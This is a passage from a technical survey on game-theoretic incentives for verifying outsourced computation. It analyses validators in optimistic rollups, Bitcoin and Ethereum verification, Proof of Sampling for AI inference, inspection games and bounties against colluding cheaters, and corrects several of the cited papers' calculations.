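Raising the validator's potential loss L lowers the rate of false claims and leaves the checking rate unchanged. If L rises from $100,000 to $1 million, successful thefts fall from 0.91 to 0.50 per billion.

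But L also makes validators worse off. In equilibrium, the validator loses qL on average whether it checks or not, which is 9 cents per claim in the example, plus whatever its locked money could have earned elsewhere. This violates the participation condition, so nobody would become a validator unless the protocol paid them. A flat fee would solve this without changing either rate, because the validator would receive it in every cell of the table.

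It is unclear whether real validators would ever settle into such an equilibrium. At one claim an hour, the first false claim would take about 125 years to appear on average, and by then the validator would have spent $1.1 million on checks. The validator's willingness to check depends entirely on whether 0.9 claims in a million are false or none are, and no validator could learn that from experience. Teutsch and Reitwießner argue that people won't check unless they believe they have a real chance of finding an error. Mamageishvili and Felten, however, expect real systems to be safer than their model because some validators are altruistic or care about their reputation.

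They also note that if somebody committed to making false claims slightly more often than C/(S + L), the validator would always check. A rational asserter wouldn't do this, since it would lose its deposit on every false claim, but the protocol's designer could. In the example, planting one error in a million claims would be enough to keep the validator checking, at least if the validator knew and believed that rate.

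### More validators, more false claims

Mamageishvili and Felten find that adding validators makes a rollup less safe. In their larger game, n validators decide independently whether to check. Those who catch a false claim split the asserter's deposit equally. Those who stay silent pay a small penalty if somebody else catches it, and lose L if nobody does.

The asserter only cares whether at least one validator checks. To keep it indifferent, the chance that nobody checks has to be S/(S + U), about 0.1% in the example, however many validators there are. With more of them, each one therefore checks less often:

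| Validators | Each one checks | False claims, per million | Successful thefts, per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 97% | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 68% | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 44% | 5.3 | 5.2 |

False claims become more common because the validators share the bounty. With twelve validators, about five check any given claim, and a validator who catches a false one can expect about $190,000 instead of $1 million. A validator also risks less by staying silent, because one of the others will almost certainly catch the claim. Each check still costs $1, so false claims have to be nearly six times as frequent as with one validator to make checking worthwhile. Twelve validators together spend five times as much on checking as one, and thefts succeed nearly six times as often.

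The last column is the rate of false claims multiplied by the 0.1% chance that nobody checks. For twelve validators, Mamageishvili and Felten's text gives a much higher failure rate, 3.4 in a million. They appear to have multiplied by the 99.9% chance that somebody checks, which gives the rate at which validators catch false claims. Their text also starts from a lower rate of false claims than their table, 3.4 per million instead of 5.3. Their formula gives 3.4 if silent validators lose the full $100,000 even when somebody else catches the false claim, and 5.3 if they lose nothing in that case. Multiplying by 0.1% instead gives a failure rate between 3 and 5 in a billion.

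The main reason to have more than one validator is that some may be offline. If two of the twelve drop out without the asserter noticing, the chance that nobody checks a claim rises from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the asserter does notice, a false claim earns it about $2.2 million on average, so it will cheat at once. With a single validator, the asserter would only have to wait for that validator to go offline.

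Outside validators don't help much either. Mamageishvili and Felten add a second validator who has no deposit but can step in if the first one misses a false claim. The first validator checks partly to avoid losing L, which keeps false claims rare. The outsider has nothing to lose and gets a reward only if the first validator hasn't checked, so the outsider never checks because the expected reward doesn't cover the cost.

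### Validators who never check

Mamageishvili and Felten assume that all validators behave alike. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, drop this assumption and find that the game has several equilibria. In most of them, some validators never check and the rest check some of the time.

In this version, the validators share a regular reward R_V when a claim goes through, whether it is true or false. Validators who expose a false claim share a bounty b, which comes out of the asserter's deposit. A validator who stays silent about a false claim pays a penalty k, but only if somebody else exposes it. If nobody does, the validators pay no penalty and still collect R_V.

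An equilibrium in which all n validators check some of the time always exists. Whether there are others depends on the ratio

(R_V/n + k)/b,

which compares what a silent validator has to lose with what a successful challenger has to gain. If the ratio is at most 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which one validator does all the checking and the others do none. Higher ratios rule out the equilibria with the fewest active validators. Liu and Zeng prove that, among the equilibria in which all the active validators check equally often, the expected loss from theft rises with their number. The best one is therefore the one with the most free-riders.

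In the example above, suppose there are twelve validators, the bounty is the full $1 million, and there is no regular reward and no penalty for silence. If all twelve check some of the time, 5.3 claims in a million are false. If one checks 99.9% of the time and the other eleven never check, only 1 claim in a million is false, because the free-riders leave the whole bounty to the one that checks. But the rules don't determine which validator checks, and if that validator goes offline, nobody is checking.

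Liu and Zeng recommend adding validators, which seems to contradict Mamageishvili and Felten, but the two models treat silent validators differently. In Mamageishvili and Felten's model, a silent validator loses most when nobody catches the false claim. Additional validators make that less likely and reduce each one's share of the bounty, so each has less reason to check. In Liu and Zeng's model, a silent validator loses money only when somebody else exposes the claim. Additional validators make that more likely, so each has more reason to check if the penalty is large enough to outweigh the smaller share of the bounty.

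Mamageishvili and Felten's formulas imply that, with no regular reward, a second validator reduces false claims only if the penalty for silence is more than half the bounty. If the asserter can steal a thousand times its deposit, as in the rollup example, a third validator helps only if the penalty is nearly seven times the bounty. Each validator would then have to deposit several times as much as the asserter, so Mamageishvili and Felten's advice to use few validators seems more practical for a valuable rollup.

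The regular reward can also increase the rate of false claims. With one validator, that rate in Liu and Zeng's model is C/(b − R_V), where C is the cost of a check, b is the bounty and R_V is the regular reward. The regular reward has this effect because a validator who exposes a false claim gets the bounty instead of it. If a check costs 1 and the bounty is 10, then 10% of claims are false with no regular reward, and 20% are false with a regular reward of 5. A flat fee doesn't have this effect, because a validator who challenges a claim keeps the fee.

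Liu and Zeng also propose paying a small refund to asserters who get caught, which is supposed to make them attempt smaller thefts. The proof doesn't work because, by its own formula, an asserter in the new equilibrium earns less than the ordinary reward for an honest claim. The asserter would do better never to cheat, so this can't be an equilibrium.

### Challenging without checking

Validators can also avoid the work of checking a claim by challenging it without looking and hoping it is false. Landis includes this option in its model, where a validator who wins a challenge receives half of the asserter's deposit and one who challenges a true claim loses its own deposit.

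In Landis's example, both deposits are s, a check costs s/24 and a successful theft is worth 24s. In the proposed equilibrium, the asserter cheats 30% of the time and the validator skips the check 20% of the time. When the validator skips the check, it still challenges 80% of the time.

However, this is not an equilibrium. Landis chooses the probabilities so that the validator earns zero on average across all its actions, but a player will only mix between actions that earn the same on average. With an asserter who cheats this often, checking earns the validator 0.11s on average, staying silent earns nothing and a blind challenge loses 0.55s. The validator would therefore earn more by checking every time, and the asserter would then stop cheating.

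Making the validator's actions equally good gives a different answer. The asserter cheats on 1 claim in 12, and the validator checks 24 times out of 25 and never challenges blindly, so one claim in 300 ends in a successful theft. Landis's main conclusion, that the intended honest outcome is not an equilibrium, is still correct, but blind challenges are not the reason at these values.

Liu and Zeng give the condition under which they would matter. Let f be what a validator loses by challenging a true claim. With one validator and no regular reward, blind challenges replace checks if

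C > bf/(b + f).

In Landis's example the right side is s/3, eight times the cost of a check. In the rollup example, if a failed challenge costs the validator its $100,000, the right side is about $91,000, and a check costs $1. Blind challenges are a danger mainly when f is close to zero, because even a cheap check then costs more than a guess. Many rollups are also safe from them because, as Liu and Zeng point out, a challenger has to prove that the claim is wrong, and a validator who hasn't done the computation can't do that.

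### Evidence from blockchains

Skipped checks cost Bitcoin miners money in July 2015, a few months before Luu and colleagues presented their paper. A stricter rule on the format of digital signatures took effect on 4 July, after miners had signalled support for it in 95% of recent blocks. Soon afterwards, a small miner that hadn't upgraded produced a block that broke the rule. Miners with about half of the network's computing power were building on new blocks without fully checking them, and they extended the invalid block even though they had signalled that they would enforce the rule. The invalid chain ran to six blocks over 100 minutes, and another, three blocks long, followed the next evening. Large miners lost more than $50,000 in income because the blocks they had added were worthless.

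Todd (2015) explained the miners' reasons on a developers' mailing list the same day. The miners were running modified software that started work on the next block before they had received and checked the last one. This saved them a few seconds to tens of seconds per block, which made a big difference because their profit margins were thin. Any invalid block would have caused the same trouble. A week later, Wilcox (2015) made the general point in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue* that any cost of verifying transactions is an incentive not to verify them.

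Teutsch and Reitwießner cite the episode as an example of the verifier's dilemma, and it fits the theory well. Skipping the check saved miners a little on every block and did no harm until somebody produced an invalid one. But the episode is limited evidence, because much of what the miners saved was time spent waiting for data, not computation. The invalid block was also an accident, so we can't infer from it how often asserters cheat when they know that validators are lazy.

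In *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) measured the incentive to skip checks on Ethereum, which then still relied on miners. They collected about 324,000 contract transactions, timed the execution of each, and used the results in a simulation of the network. In the basic set-up, ten miners have equal computing power and one of them skips all checks. Every block is valid, so skipping carries no risk. They simulated three days of operation 100 times for each setting.

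The gain from skipping checks depends on how much work a block contains. Ethereum measures this work in units called gas and limits the gas per block. At the 2020 limit of 8 million, checking a block took 0.23 seconds on average, out of about 12 seconds between blocks, and the miner who skipped checks earned less than 2% extra. At 128 million, checking took 3.2 seconds and the gain was about 22%. Smaller miners gain more because they have more blocks from others to check. A miner with 40% of the network's computing power would gain only about 14% at the higher limit.

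These figures are upper estimates, since Alharby and colleagues assume that every block is full and contains only programs, which take longer to check than simple payments. The figures also describe what a miner could earn by skipping checks, not what miners did. In 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system based on deposits, so the percentages no longer apply to it directly.

Alharby and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first speeds up checking by running transactions in parallel. With four processors, and 40% of transactions still having to run one after another, the gain from skipping checks fell by almost half. The second plants errors, using a special miner that produces only invalid blocks. When 4% of blocks were invalid, a miner with a tenth of the computing power lost about 5% of its income by skipping checks at the 8 million limit, but still gained 13.6% at 128 million.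 This matches the formula C/(S + L), in which the rate of false results needed to make checking worthwhile rises with the cost of the check.

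## Random recomputation by validators: a protocol with an honest equilibrium

In the rollup games, validators decide for themselves whether to check a result, and they can skip the work because an approval looks the same either way. In Zhang and Wang's Proof of Sampling, a random draw determines which results validators check, and a validator has to compute f(x) and report the value. Under Zhang and Wang's assumptions, everybody then computes correctly, and in their example fewer than one result in a hundred has to be computed a second time.

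### How the protocol works

The participants are nodes, computers whose owners have each put down a deposit S. Every node knows the program f and the input x. A round goes as follows:

1. The protocol picks a node at random to be the asserter. The asserter computes f(x) and submits its result.
2. With probability p, the protocol orders a check. Otherwise the asserter receives R_A and the round ends.
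3. For a check, the protocol picks n validators at random from the network. Each computes f(x) separately and submits its own result.
4. If all the results match, the protocol accepts them. The asserter receives R_A and each validator receives R_V/n.
5. If any results differ, arbitration determines who was honest. An honest asserter still receives R_A, and the m honest validators share R_V. Every dishonest node loses S.

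The asserter submits its result before the draw, so it can't choose to compute honestly only when it will be checked. It also doesn't know who its validators will be, so it can't agree on a false result with them in advance. The validators learn each other's identities only after the draw, and the protocol hides all results until everyone has finished, which is meant to stop validators from copying. Hyperbolic (2024), the company where Zhang and Wang developed the protocol, has the nodes send their commitments to an orchestrator, which coordinates the round. A commitment is typically a hash, which fixes a result without revealing it.

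### What the proof assumes

One of Zhang and Wang's three assumptions is that a validator who isn't colluding with the asserter will match the asserter's result only if both did the computation honestly. This rules out a lucky guess at the right answer and two independent cheats arriving at the same wrong one.

Another assumption is that being paid for honest work is better than losing the deposit, for asserters and validators alike. For a validator, this means R_V/n − C > −S.

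The last assumption is that the asserter controls at most a fraction r of the nodes. In a large network, the asserter then controls each validator drawn with probability at most r, and all n validators with probability at most r^n.

The proof also assumes that arbitration always reaches the right verdict and that honest nodes get identical results. Honest nodes running the same AI model can get different results, because different machines can round intermediate numbers differently. Zhang and Wang therefore prescribe arithmetic that rounds the same way on every machine, and they give the asserter and the validator the same random seed.

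### Why validators compute

A validator that isn't colluding with anyone earns R_V/m − C if it computes f(x), which is at least R_V/n − C. If it makes up a result, that result matches nobody else's, arbitration follows, and the validator loses S. This is true whether or not the asserter was honest, so honest work is a dominant strategy for the validator.

The theorem of Zhao and colleagues, which rules out an equilibrium where everyone is honest, doesn't apply here because it covers only reports with two possible values. A lazy validator can approve a result without working, but it can't report the value of f(x) without finding it out. Validators also earn their reward by confirming a correct result, so their pay no longer depends on how often asserters cheat.

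The validator's incentive is also much stronger than the asserter's, because somebody always compares its result with another one. Suppose there is one validator, and a shortcut that costs c' gives the right result with probability q. Against an honest asserter, the validator prefers to do the full computation if

(1 − q)(R_V + S) > C − c'.

This is the incentive condition for random audits with a checking probability of 1. If the reward and deposit together are about 150 times the computation cost, a free guess must be right more than 99.3% of the time to be more profitable than computing. The asserter is harder to keep honest because its result usually goes unchecked.

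### The asserter's condition

The asserter may have partners among the validators, so we have to count the earnings of the whole colluding group. If the asserter computes honestly, the group earns R_A − C from the asserter's own job. In a check, on average a fraction r of the validators belong to the group, and they can copy the asserter's correct result at no cost. The group's average earnings from honest work are therefore

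R_A − C + prR_V.

If the asserter cheats, there are three cases:

- With probability 1 − p there is no check, and the group gains U₁, the most it can get from an unchecked fraud.
- With probability pr^n there is a check and every validator belongs to the group. They all confirm the false result, and the group gains U₂.
- Otherwise there is a check and at least one validator is an outsider. The results differ, and the asserter loses S.

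In the last case, any partners who were drawn do best to betray the asserter. The outsider's result will expose the fraud anyway, so they compute f(x) and collect their share of R_V instead of losing more deposits. Because the asserter never did the computation, they must pay C once, and can then share the result among themselves. Their total expected reward is p(r − r^n)R_V.

The cost C arises only if at least one partner and at least one outsider were drawn, which has a probability of 1 − r^n − (1 − r)^n. Subtracting the average earnings of a cheating group from those of an honest one gives Zhang and Wang's Theorem 1. The asserter has a dominant strategy to be honest if and only if

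R_A − C + pS − (1 − p)U₁ + (1 − r^n − (1 − r)^n)pC > pr^n(U₂ + S − R_V).

On the left, R_A − C is what honest work earns, pS is the expected loss of the deposit, and (1 − p)U₁ is the expected gain from unchecked fraud. The pC term is the cost of the betrayal. The right side corrects for checks where all the validators are partners, in which case the group keeps its deposit and gains U₂.

The proof in the appendix doesn't quite lead to this inequality. It charges C to the cheating group whenever a check exposes the fraud, even if no partner was drawn and nobody in the group computed anything. This puts a factor of 1 − r^n in front of pC and makes cheating look slightly more expensive than it is. The theorem leaves out the mistaken charge, so the calculations below use the theorem. In the numerical example, the appendix version would lower the required checking probability only from 0.735%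 to 0.730%.

The word "dominant" is justified only because of the assumption about matching. In the two-by-two game, the asserter's best choice depended on whether it expected the validator to check. Here, a false result fails to match any outsider's result, even a guessed one, so a lazy validator would expose the asserter as surely as a diligent one.

### Checking AI inference

Zhang and Wang apply the protocol to AI inference as spML (sampling-based machine learning). A user sends a signed request to a randomly selected server, which returns a signed output and a hash of it. With probability p, the protocol selects another server, and the user sends it the same request and compares the two hashes. If they match, both servers receive R, and the user gets back part of the base fee.

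This refund gives the user a reason to compare the hashes. If they differ, the user publishes them, and the servers publish the requests they received, so a user can't frame a server by sending two different requests. All the nodes then vote, and two-thirds of them must agree to reach a verdict. A dishonest server loses S, and the user gets the fee back plus compensation of S/3.

With one validator and equal rewards, the theorem becomes much simpler. An asserter who cheats without a check keeps R, so U₁ = R. If its own partner does the check, the two collect both rewards without any work, so U₂ = 2R. For n = 1 the term with pC disappears, because a single validator is either a partner or an outsider. What remains is

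p(1 − r)(R + S) > C,

or, solved for the checking probability,

p > C/((1 − r)(R + S)).

If nobody colludes, this is the same condition as for random audits by the client. Collusion weakens it by a factor of 1 − r, because a check by a colluding partner is useless.

In Zhang and Wang's example, the reward is 1.2C, the deposit is 150C and the asserter controls 10% of the network. Then (1 − r)(R + S) is 0.9 × 151.2C, or about 136C, so the checking probability has to be just over 1/136, or 0.735%, which is the figure they give. The checks add 0.735% to the network's computing.

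A second validator would hardly help in this example. The table applies Theorem 1 to larger checks, assuming that a group controlling every validator collects all the rewards.

| Validators per check | Checking probability needed | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735% | 0.735% |
| 2 | 0.667% | 1.33% |
| 3 | 0.661% | 1.98% |

With two validators, a check is almost never assigned only to partners, so the protocol can check a little less often. But each check takes twice as much computation. Checks by more validators become useful when a successful fraud is worth far more than the computing it saves.

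These figures describe a server that does no work and is always wrong. For a server that runs a smaller model instead, (C − c')/(1 − q) replaces C in the condition, as with random audits. For long answers, q is close to zero because the hashes match only if the two texts are identical. If the smaller model costs a fifth as much to run, the required checking probability falls to 0.59%, so Zhang and Wang's figure is higher than necessary. For short answers, their figure can be far too low. If the smaller model picks the same option on a multiple-choice question 60% of the time, the protocol has to check 1.47% of results. For a free guess that is right 99% of the time, it has to check 73.5%, which would remove most of the advantage over recomputing everything.

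### The comparison with an optimistic protocol

Zhang and Wang compare spML with opML, in which a server's answer stands unless a validator challenges it. In their model of opML, validators get no pay for confirming correct answers. A validator who catches a fraud gains 100C after its costs, and the server's reward and deposit are the same as before. With C = 1, the payoffs are as follows, the asserter's first:

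| | Validator checks | Validator doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserter computes** | 0.2, −1 | 0.2, 0 |
| **Asserter cheats** | −150, 100 | 1.2, 0 |

As in the rollup games, the only equilibrium is mixed. If the asserter cheats with probability q, checking earns the validator 100q − (1 − q) on average, which is zero when q = 1/101, or 0.99%. If the validator checks with probability p, cheating earns the asserter 1.2 − 151.2p on average, which equals the 0.2 from honest work when p = 1/151.2, or 0.66%. Since 99.34% of answers go unchecked, about 0.98% of all answers are false and undetected. A user who sends 50 requests a day would receive an undetected false answer about once every two days.

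When nobody colludes, validators check 0.66% of answers in both opML and spML, yet about 1% of answers are false in opML and none are in spML. This rate is C/(R + S), which the spML condition requires without collusion. spML needs 0.735% only because Zhang and Wang assume 10% collusion there and none in opML. They conclude that spML is "clearly the superior choice", and eliminating fraud with 0.735% extra computing looks like a large improvement, but the validators in opML already do nearly as much checking.

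Larger bounties would reduce uncaught fraud but not eliminate it. Even if the validator who caught the fraud received the whole deposit of 150C, or 149C after the cost of the check, the rate of uncaught fraud would fall only from 0.98% to 0.66%. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the general rule that, in games of this kind, each player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. Doubling the deposit to 300C with the same bounty would therefore halve the validator's checking rate and leave the asserter's cheating rate at 0.99%. In spML, doubling the deposit also halves the number of checks required, but the asserter stays honest.

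Most of the difference between the protocols comes from who decides how often to check. Validators decide in opML and keep checking only as long as there is some fraud to find, whereas the rules of spML fix the rate, so checks continue even when every answer is correct.

In opML, validators cover their costs from the deposits of the cheaters they catch. Nobody cheats in spML, so the network has to pay for the checks from its ordinary income. At a reward of 1.2C per check, this comes to about 0.009C per answer, a small cost that keeps the checks from depending on fraud for their funding.

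Hyperbolic also argues that AI users can't be expected to wait ten days while a network verifies an answer. Zhang and Wang's protocol lets the user rely on an answer immediately, since a rational asserter has no reason to falsify it. If an asserter falsifies one anyway, the user will most likely never find out, because more than 99% of answers go unchecked.

### Committing to a checking rate

Game theorists have studied this difference since the 1960s in inspection games, which began with arms control. An inspector decides whether to inspect, and an inspectee decides whether to break the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field, including applications to auditing and environmental surveillance. It also covers inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces and commits to a strategy before the inspectee acts.

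Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector does better by committing to inspect with the same probability it would use in the mixed equilibrium. The inspectee earns the same as in that equilibrium but now always acts legally. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates the result for any two-by-two game with the same cycle of best responses.

To see why, suppose a client loses 100C from every wrong answer it accepts, a check costs C, and the asserter has the same payoffs as in the table above. If the client makes no commitment, the asserter cheats 1% of the time and the client checks 0.66% of the time. The client then loses an average of C per answer, counting only its losses from wrong answers and the cost of its checks. The next table shows what happens if the client commits to a checking rate instead.

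| Client's checking rate | Asserter's best response | Client's average loss per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | always cheat | 100C |
| 0.60% | always cheat | 99.4C |
| 0.67% | always compute | 0.0067C |
| 1% | always compute | 0.01C |
| 10% | always compute | 0.1C |

By committing to 0.67%, the client cuts its average loss from C to 0.0067C without checking noticeably more often. The asserter earns 0.2C per answer in either case. At exactly 1/151.2 the asserter would be indifferent, but the client can make honesty the better choice by checking slightly more often. Von Stengel credits Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir with arguing that the leadership game therefore has only one reasonable outcome, in which the inspectee acts legally.

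The table also shows that a client who sets the rate just below the threshold gets a false answer almost every time, a risk the mixed equilibrium doesn't have. The threshold depends on the asserter's computation cost and the extent of collusion, neither of which the client knows exactly, so a wide margin makes sense. Raising the rate from 0.67% to 1% costs only 0.0033C per answer.

To produce honest work, the commitment must also come from the client or from a protocol that acts for the client. Von Stengel's result requires that the inspector prefer legal behaviour to violations when it inspects at the equilibrium rate. A client has this preference, but a validator whose income comes from bounties does not. In Zhang and Wang's model of opML, a validator who could commit would announce a checking rate just below 0.66%. The asserter would then cheat on every answer, and the validator would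 catch enough frauds to earn about 0.66C per answer instead of nothing.

Even then, the announced rate would be meaningless if validators could submit a simple "approve" instead of a value they have to compute.

### When the number of checks is fixed

Von Stengel mainly studies an inspector who has a fixed budget of inspections, rather than a rate, to spread over a larger number of periods. The inspectee keeps count of the inspections. In the leadership version of this game, the inspectee acts legally while any inspections remain and breaks the rules at every opportunity once they run out.

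Suppose a client has 100 jobs for one asserter and can check only one of them. If the asserter is caught cheating, it loses 150 times what it gains from an unchecked fraud, roughly the ratio in Zhang and Wang's example, and the client stops dealing with it. By von Stengel's formulas, the client should check the first job with probability 1/250, the second with probability 1/249 if it hasn't yet used its check, and so on. The check is then equally likely to fall on any of the first 99 jobs, and there is about a 60% chance that it is still unused when the last job comes. The asserter works honestly until it sees the check, then cheats on every later job, about 20 of the 100 on average.

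If the client instead checks each job independently with probability 0.67%, it needs only two-thirds of a check per hundred jobs on average, and the asserter never gains by cheating. The asserter can't use past checks to predict the next one. However, the client can't fix its bill in advance, since it will occasionally pay for two or three checks in a hundred jobs. A protocol loses the advantage of independent checks if it caps its spending on checks in each period and lets asserters see how much is left.

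### Draws that nobody can predict

As with random audits, all of this depends on the asserter being unable to foresee or influence the draw. An asserter who knew which answers would be checked could cheat on the others without losing its deposit, so a larger deposit would not deter it. A client should not be able to influence the draw either. Von Stengel describes the inspector's commitment as a roulette wheel whose probabilities others can verify, which protects both sides.

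Proof of Sampling gets some of this protection from its timing, since the draw comes after the asserter has submitted its result. Other networks save time by sending a job to all the nodes at once, so they have to hide which jobs belong together. *Crynux's Verifiable Secret Sampling* describes one way to do this. For a check, the application that wants the result creates three tasks with the same underlying identifier. It combines the identifier with a different random number for each task and publishes only the hashes. The three tasks look unrelated to a node, so it can't tell whether anyone else is doing the same work.

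After the nodes finish, the application reveals the identifier, and the blockchain checks that the three tasks belonged together. Without this check, a dishonest application could group unrelated tasks, whose results would differ, and get honest nodes penalised. The selection uses a verifiable random function, which produces an unpredictable number and a proof that nobody tampered with it.

Hyperbolic's own network relies partly on trusted validator nodes for protection, and it sets the checking rate according to a server's reputation and stake. If the validators are trustworthy, an asserter can't collude with them, and the condition goes back to p(R + S) > C. But the network then needs some other reason to trust its validators, and the original protocol was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

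The protocol can check reputable servers less often and still meet the condition only if those servers have more to lose. With the rewards and deposits in Zhang and Wang's example, a server checked on 0.33% of its answers would need about 300C at stake instead of 150C. Some of that stake could be the future income the server would lose with its reputation.

### Who would agree to be a validator

Zhang and Wang require only that R_V/n − C be greater than −S, which lets validators work at a loss, just as the matching assumption does for asserters. To meet the participation condition, R_V/n must be at least C plus some compensation for the money locked in the deposit, so the total reward for a check must grow with the number of validators.

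The numerical example meets this requirement, with one validator and a reward of 1.2C, but the theorem does not ensure it. If the reward were 0.5C for each job, the formula would still give a checking probability of about 0.74%, and honesty would still be an equilibrium under the theorem, although every node would lose 0.5C each time it worked.

A network could pay less for checks if every node had to serve in both roles. In the example, an asserter makes a profit of 0.2C per answer. An unpaid check would cost a node C, but fewer than 1% of answers are checked, so the average profit across both roles would still be about 0.19C per answer. This works only if nodes can't refuse unpaid checks, so the protocol would have to treat a refusal like a wrong result. Paying 1.2C for each check is simpler and adds less than 1% to what the network already pays asserters.

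### Whether the equilibrium is unique

The abstract of the May 2024 version of Zhang and Wang's paper states that the protocol has a unique Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. The argument is that if honest work is strictly the best choice for every player, whatever the others do, no other combination of strategies can be an equilibrium. The abstract of a later version claims "a pure strategy Nash Equilibrium" but no longer calls it unique.

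The weaker claim, that honesty is an equilibrium, is easier to defend, because a node that cheats while the others are honest has no other wrong answer to match. To show that this equilibrium is unique, the proof must also rule out equilibria in which many nodes cheat at once. It does so by assuming that nodes cheating independently never produce the same wrong answer, which can fail if two servers run the same smaller model with the same random seed.

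## When identical wrong answers also pay: uniqueness, bounties and copying

A protocol that compares results catches cheating only if the results differ. Zhang and Wang assume that the results of independent cheating never match. In *Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data*, two cloud companies answer the same database query. Nix and Kantarcioglu (2012) similarly treat the chance that two false answers agree as negligible, because neither company knows how the other would cheat.

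That is reasonable if cheats make up answers at random. But a cheat looks for the plausible answer that takes the least work, and that answer is often obvious to everyone. In *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido, 2022), small devices pay nearby computers to find objects in video frames. The obvious answer for a computer that skips the work is that the frame contains no object, so two cheats can agree without communicating.

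### Two asserters and one job

Suppose the client gives one job to two asserters and recomputes it only if their results differ. As in the earlier examples, the reward and the deposit are both 5 and the computation costs 1. Both asserters know the same shortcut, which costs nothing and always gives the same wrong answer. The table lists one asserter's payoff.

| | The other computes | The other takes the shortcut |
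|---|---|---|
| **Compute** | 4 | 4 |
| **Take the shortcut** | −5 | 5 |
| **Compute, with a bounty of 5** | 4 | 9 |

Without a bounty, the game has two pure-strategy equilibria, one where both asserters compute and one where both take the shortcut. If the other asserter computes, computing earns 4 and taking the shortcut loses 5. If the other takes the shortcut, computing earns 4 and taking the shortcut earns 5, because the client never checks matching answers. Both asserters earn more in the cheating equilibrium, where the client pays 10 for a wrong answer.

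Belenkiy and colleagues remove this equilibrium with a bounty b, an extra payment for being right when another participant was wrong. With a bounty of 5, an asserter who computes while the other cheats earns 9 instead of 5. Computing is now the best choice whatever the other does, so only the honest equilibrium remains. The asserters are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both would earn more if they cheated together, but each earns more by computing. The client pays the bounty only if somebody cheats, and the cheater's deposit covers it.

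More generally, let the shortcut cost c' and give the right answer with probability q. Two cheats earn R − c' each. An asserter who computes instead earns R − C + b(1 − q), since the results differ only when the shortcut is wrong. The bounty therefore removes the cheating equilibrium if

b(1 − q) > C − c'.

Honesty is also an equilibrium only if an asserter with an honest partner prefers to compute, which requires (R + S)(1 − q) > C − c'.

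Belenkiy and colleagues' Theorem 6 gives different conditions. It requires a bounty of at least R/(1 − q), which is 5 in the example, although anything above 1 would be enough. As with their rule for fines, the client can set the larger bounty without estimating anyone's costs. The theorem also allows any fine above zero, which is enough only if the shortcut is almost never right. In the radio telescope job, where "no" is right 99% of the time, an asserter with an honest partner earns 4.9 on average by guessing and 4 by computing, even with a fine of 5. To prevent this, the reward and deposit would have to total more than 100, and the bounty would also have to exceed 100.

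Belenkiy and colleagues use hashes of intermediate states to bring q close to zero, which makes a moderate fine and bounty sufficient. The bounty is still necessary because two cheats could match by both sending "no" with an all-zero hash.

Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido also use a bounty, but in their payoff table an honest party receives the whole bounty whenever the other party cheats. If 90% of frames are empty and the cheater always answers "empty" without computing, the two results differ only one time in ten, so the honest party earns the bounty only that often. The bounty then has to be ten times as large as their table implies.

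A client can also count on some asserters being honest by nature. Belenkiy and colleagues' Theorem 4 assumes that a fraction h of them always compute and that the client picks m of them at random for each job. If all the cheats give the same answer, the client catches one of them only when at least one of the other m − 1 asserters is honest, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − h)^(m−1).

If 5% of asserters are honest and two do each job, a cheater has a 5% chance of being exposed by the other asserter, and by the rule of Belenkiy and colleagues the fine has to be 19 times the reward. With ten asserters per job, the chance is 37% and a fine of 1.7 times the reward is enough, but the client pays for ten computations. A client that can recompute results itself would get the same 5% chance of catching a cheater by auditing one result in twenty.

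Theorem 5 combines the two methods, with the client also recomputing a share t of the jobs on which all the results agree. Its formula for the chance of a check, 1 − (1 − t)(h^m + (1 − h)^m), contains a mistake, because the term h^m covers groups where everybody is honest, and these can't include a cheat. The chance of catching a cheat should be 1 − (1 − t)(1 − h)^(m−1). If a quarter of asserters are honest, two do each job and t is 10%, the theorem gives 44% and the corrected formula gives 33%. The correction raises the required fine from 1.3 to 2.1 times the reward.

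The bounty works best when the same asserters don't meet repeatedly. In the example, an asserter who betrays a fellow cheat gains 4 once. If the two compute honestly from then on, each earns 1 less on every later job than if they had kept cheating together. Two asserters who expect to share more than four further jobs, and don't know which will be the last, could therefore keep cheating despite the bounty. Belenkiy and colleagues avoid this by having the client draw a new group for every job.

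### One cheap model and one random seed

Cheats are unusually likely to match under Proof of Sampling. Its fixed rounding and shared random seed keep honest results identical, but they also make dishonest results identical if two nodes both run the 13-billion-parameter model instead of the 70-billion-parameter one. Zhang and Wang's matching assumption rules this case out. The results below follow from applying their payment rule without that assumption, and are not theirs.

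The version for AI inference, which uses one validator per check, has a second equilibrium in pure strategies, in which every node runs the smaller model. The asserter and the validator then each earn R − c'. A validator who switches to the full model disagrees with the asserter, wins the arbitration and receives R, the same reward as before, but spends C instead of c'. An asserter who switches also receives R and spends more, so neither gains by switching alone.

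No deposit is large enough to remove this equilibrium, because no one loses a deposit when all the results match. More frequent checks don't help either. The nodes also have a good reason to prefer this equilibrium: with a reward of 1.2C and a model that costs a fifth as much to run, they make a profit of 1.0C per job instead of 0.2C.

With two or more validators, the payment rule contains a hidden bounty. A validator gets R_V/n if all the results match, but all of R_V if it is the only honest one. When everyone else runs the smaller model, a validator therefore gains by running the full one if

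R_V(1 − 1/n) > C − c'.

This assumes that the smaller model's answer always differs from the right one, which is nearly true for long texts. Any network that satisfies the participation condition for validators then also satisfies this condition, provided the shortcut costs something. Since R_V is at least nC, the left side is at least (n − 1)C, which is at least C because n is at least 2.

The honest equilibrium is then unique again, as long as no nodes have agreed to cheat together. A validator does best by computing, regardless of what the others do. If at least one other validator in the check is honest, a validator that cheats loses its deposit, and if no other is honest, a validator that computes collects all of R_V. An asserter who knows this expects the validators to be honest, so it does best by computing too.

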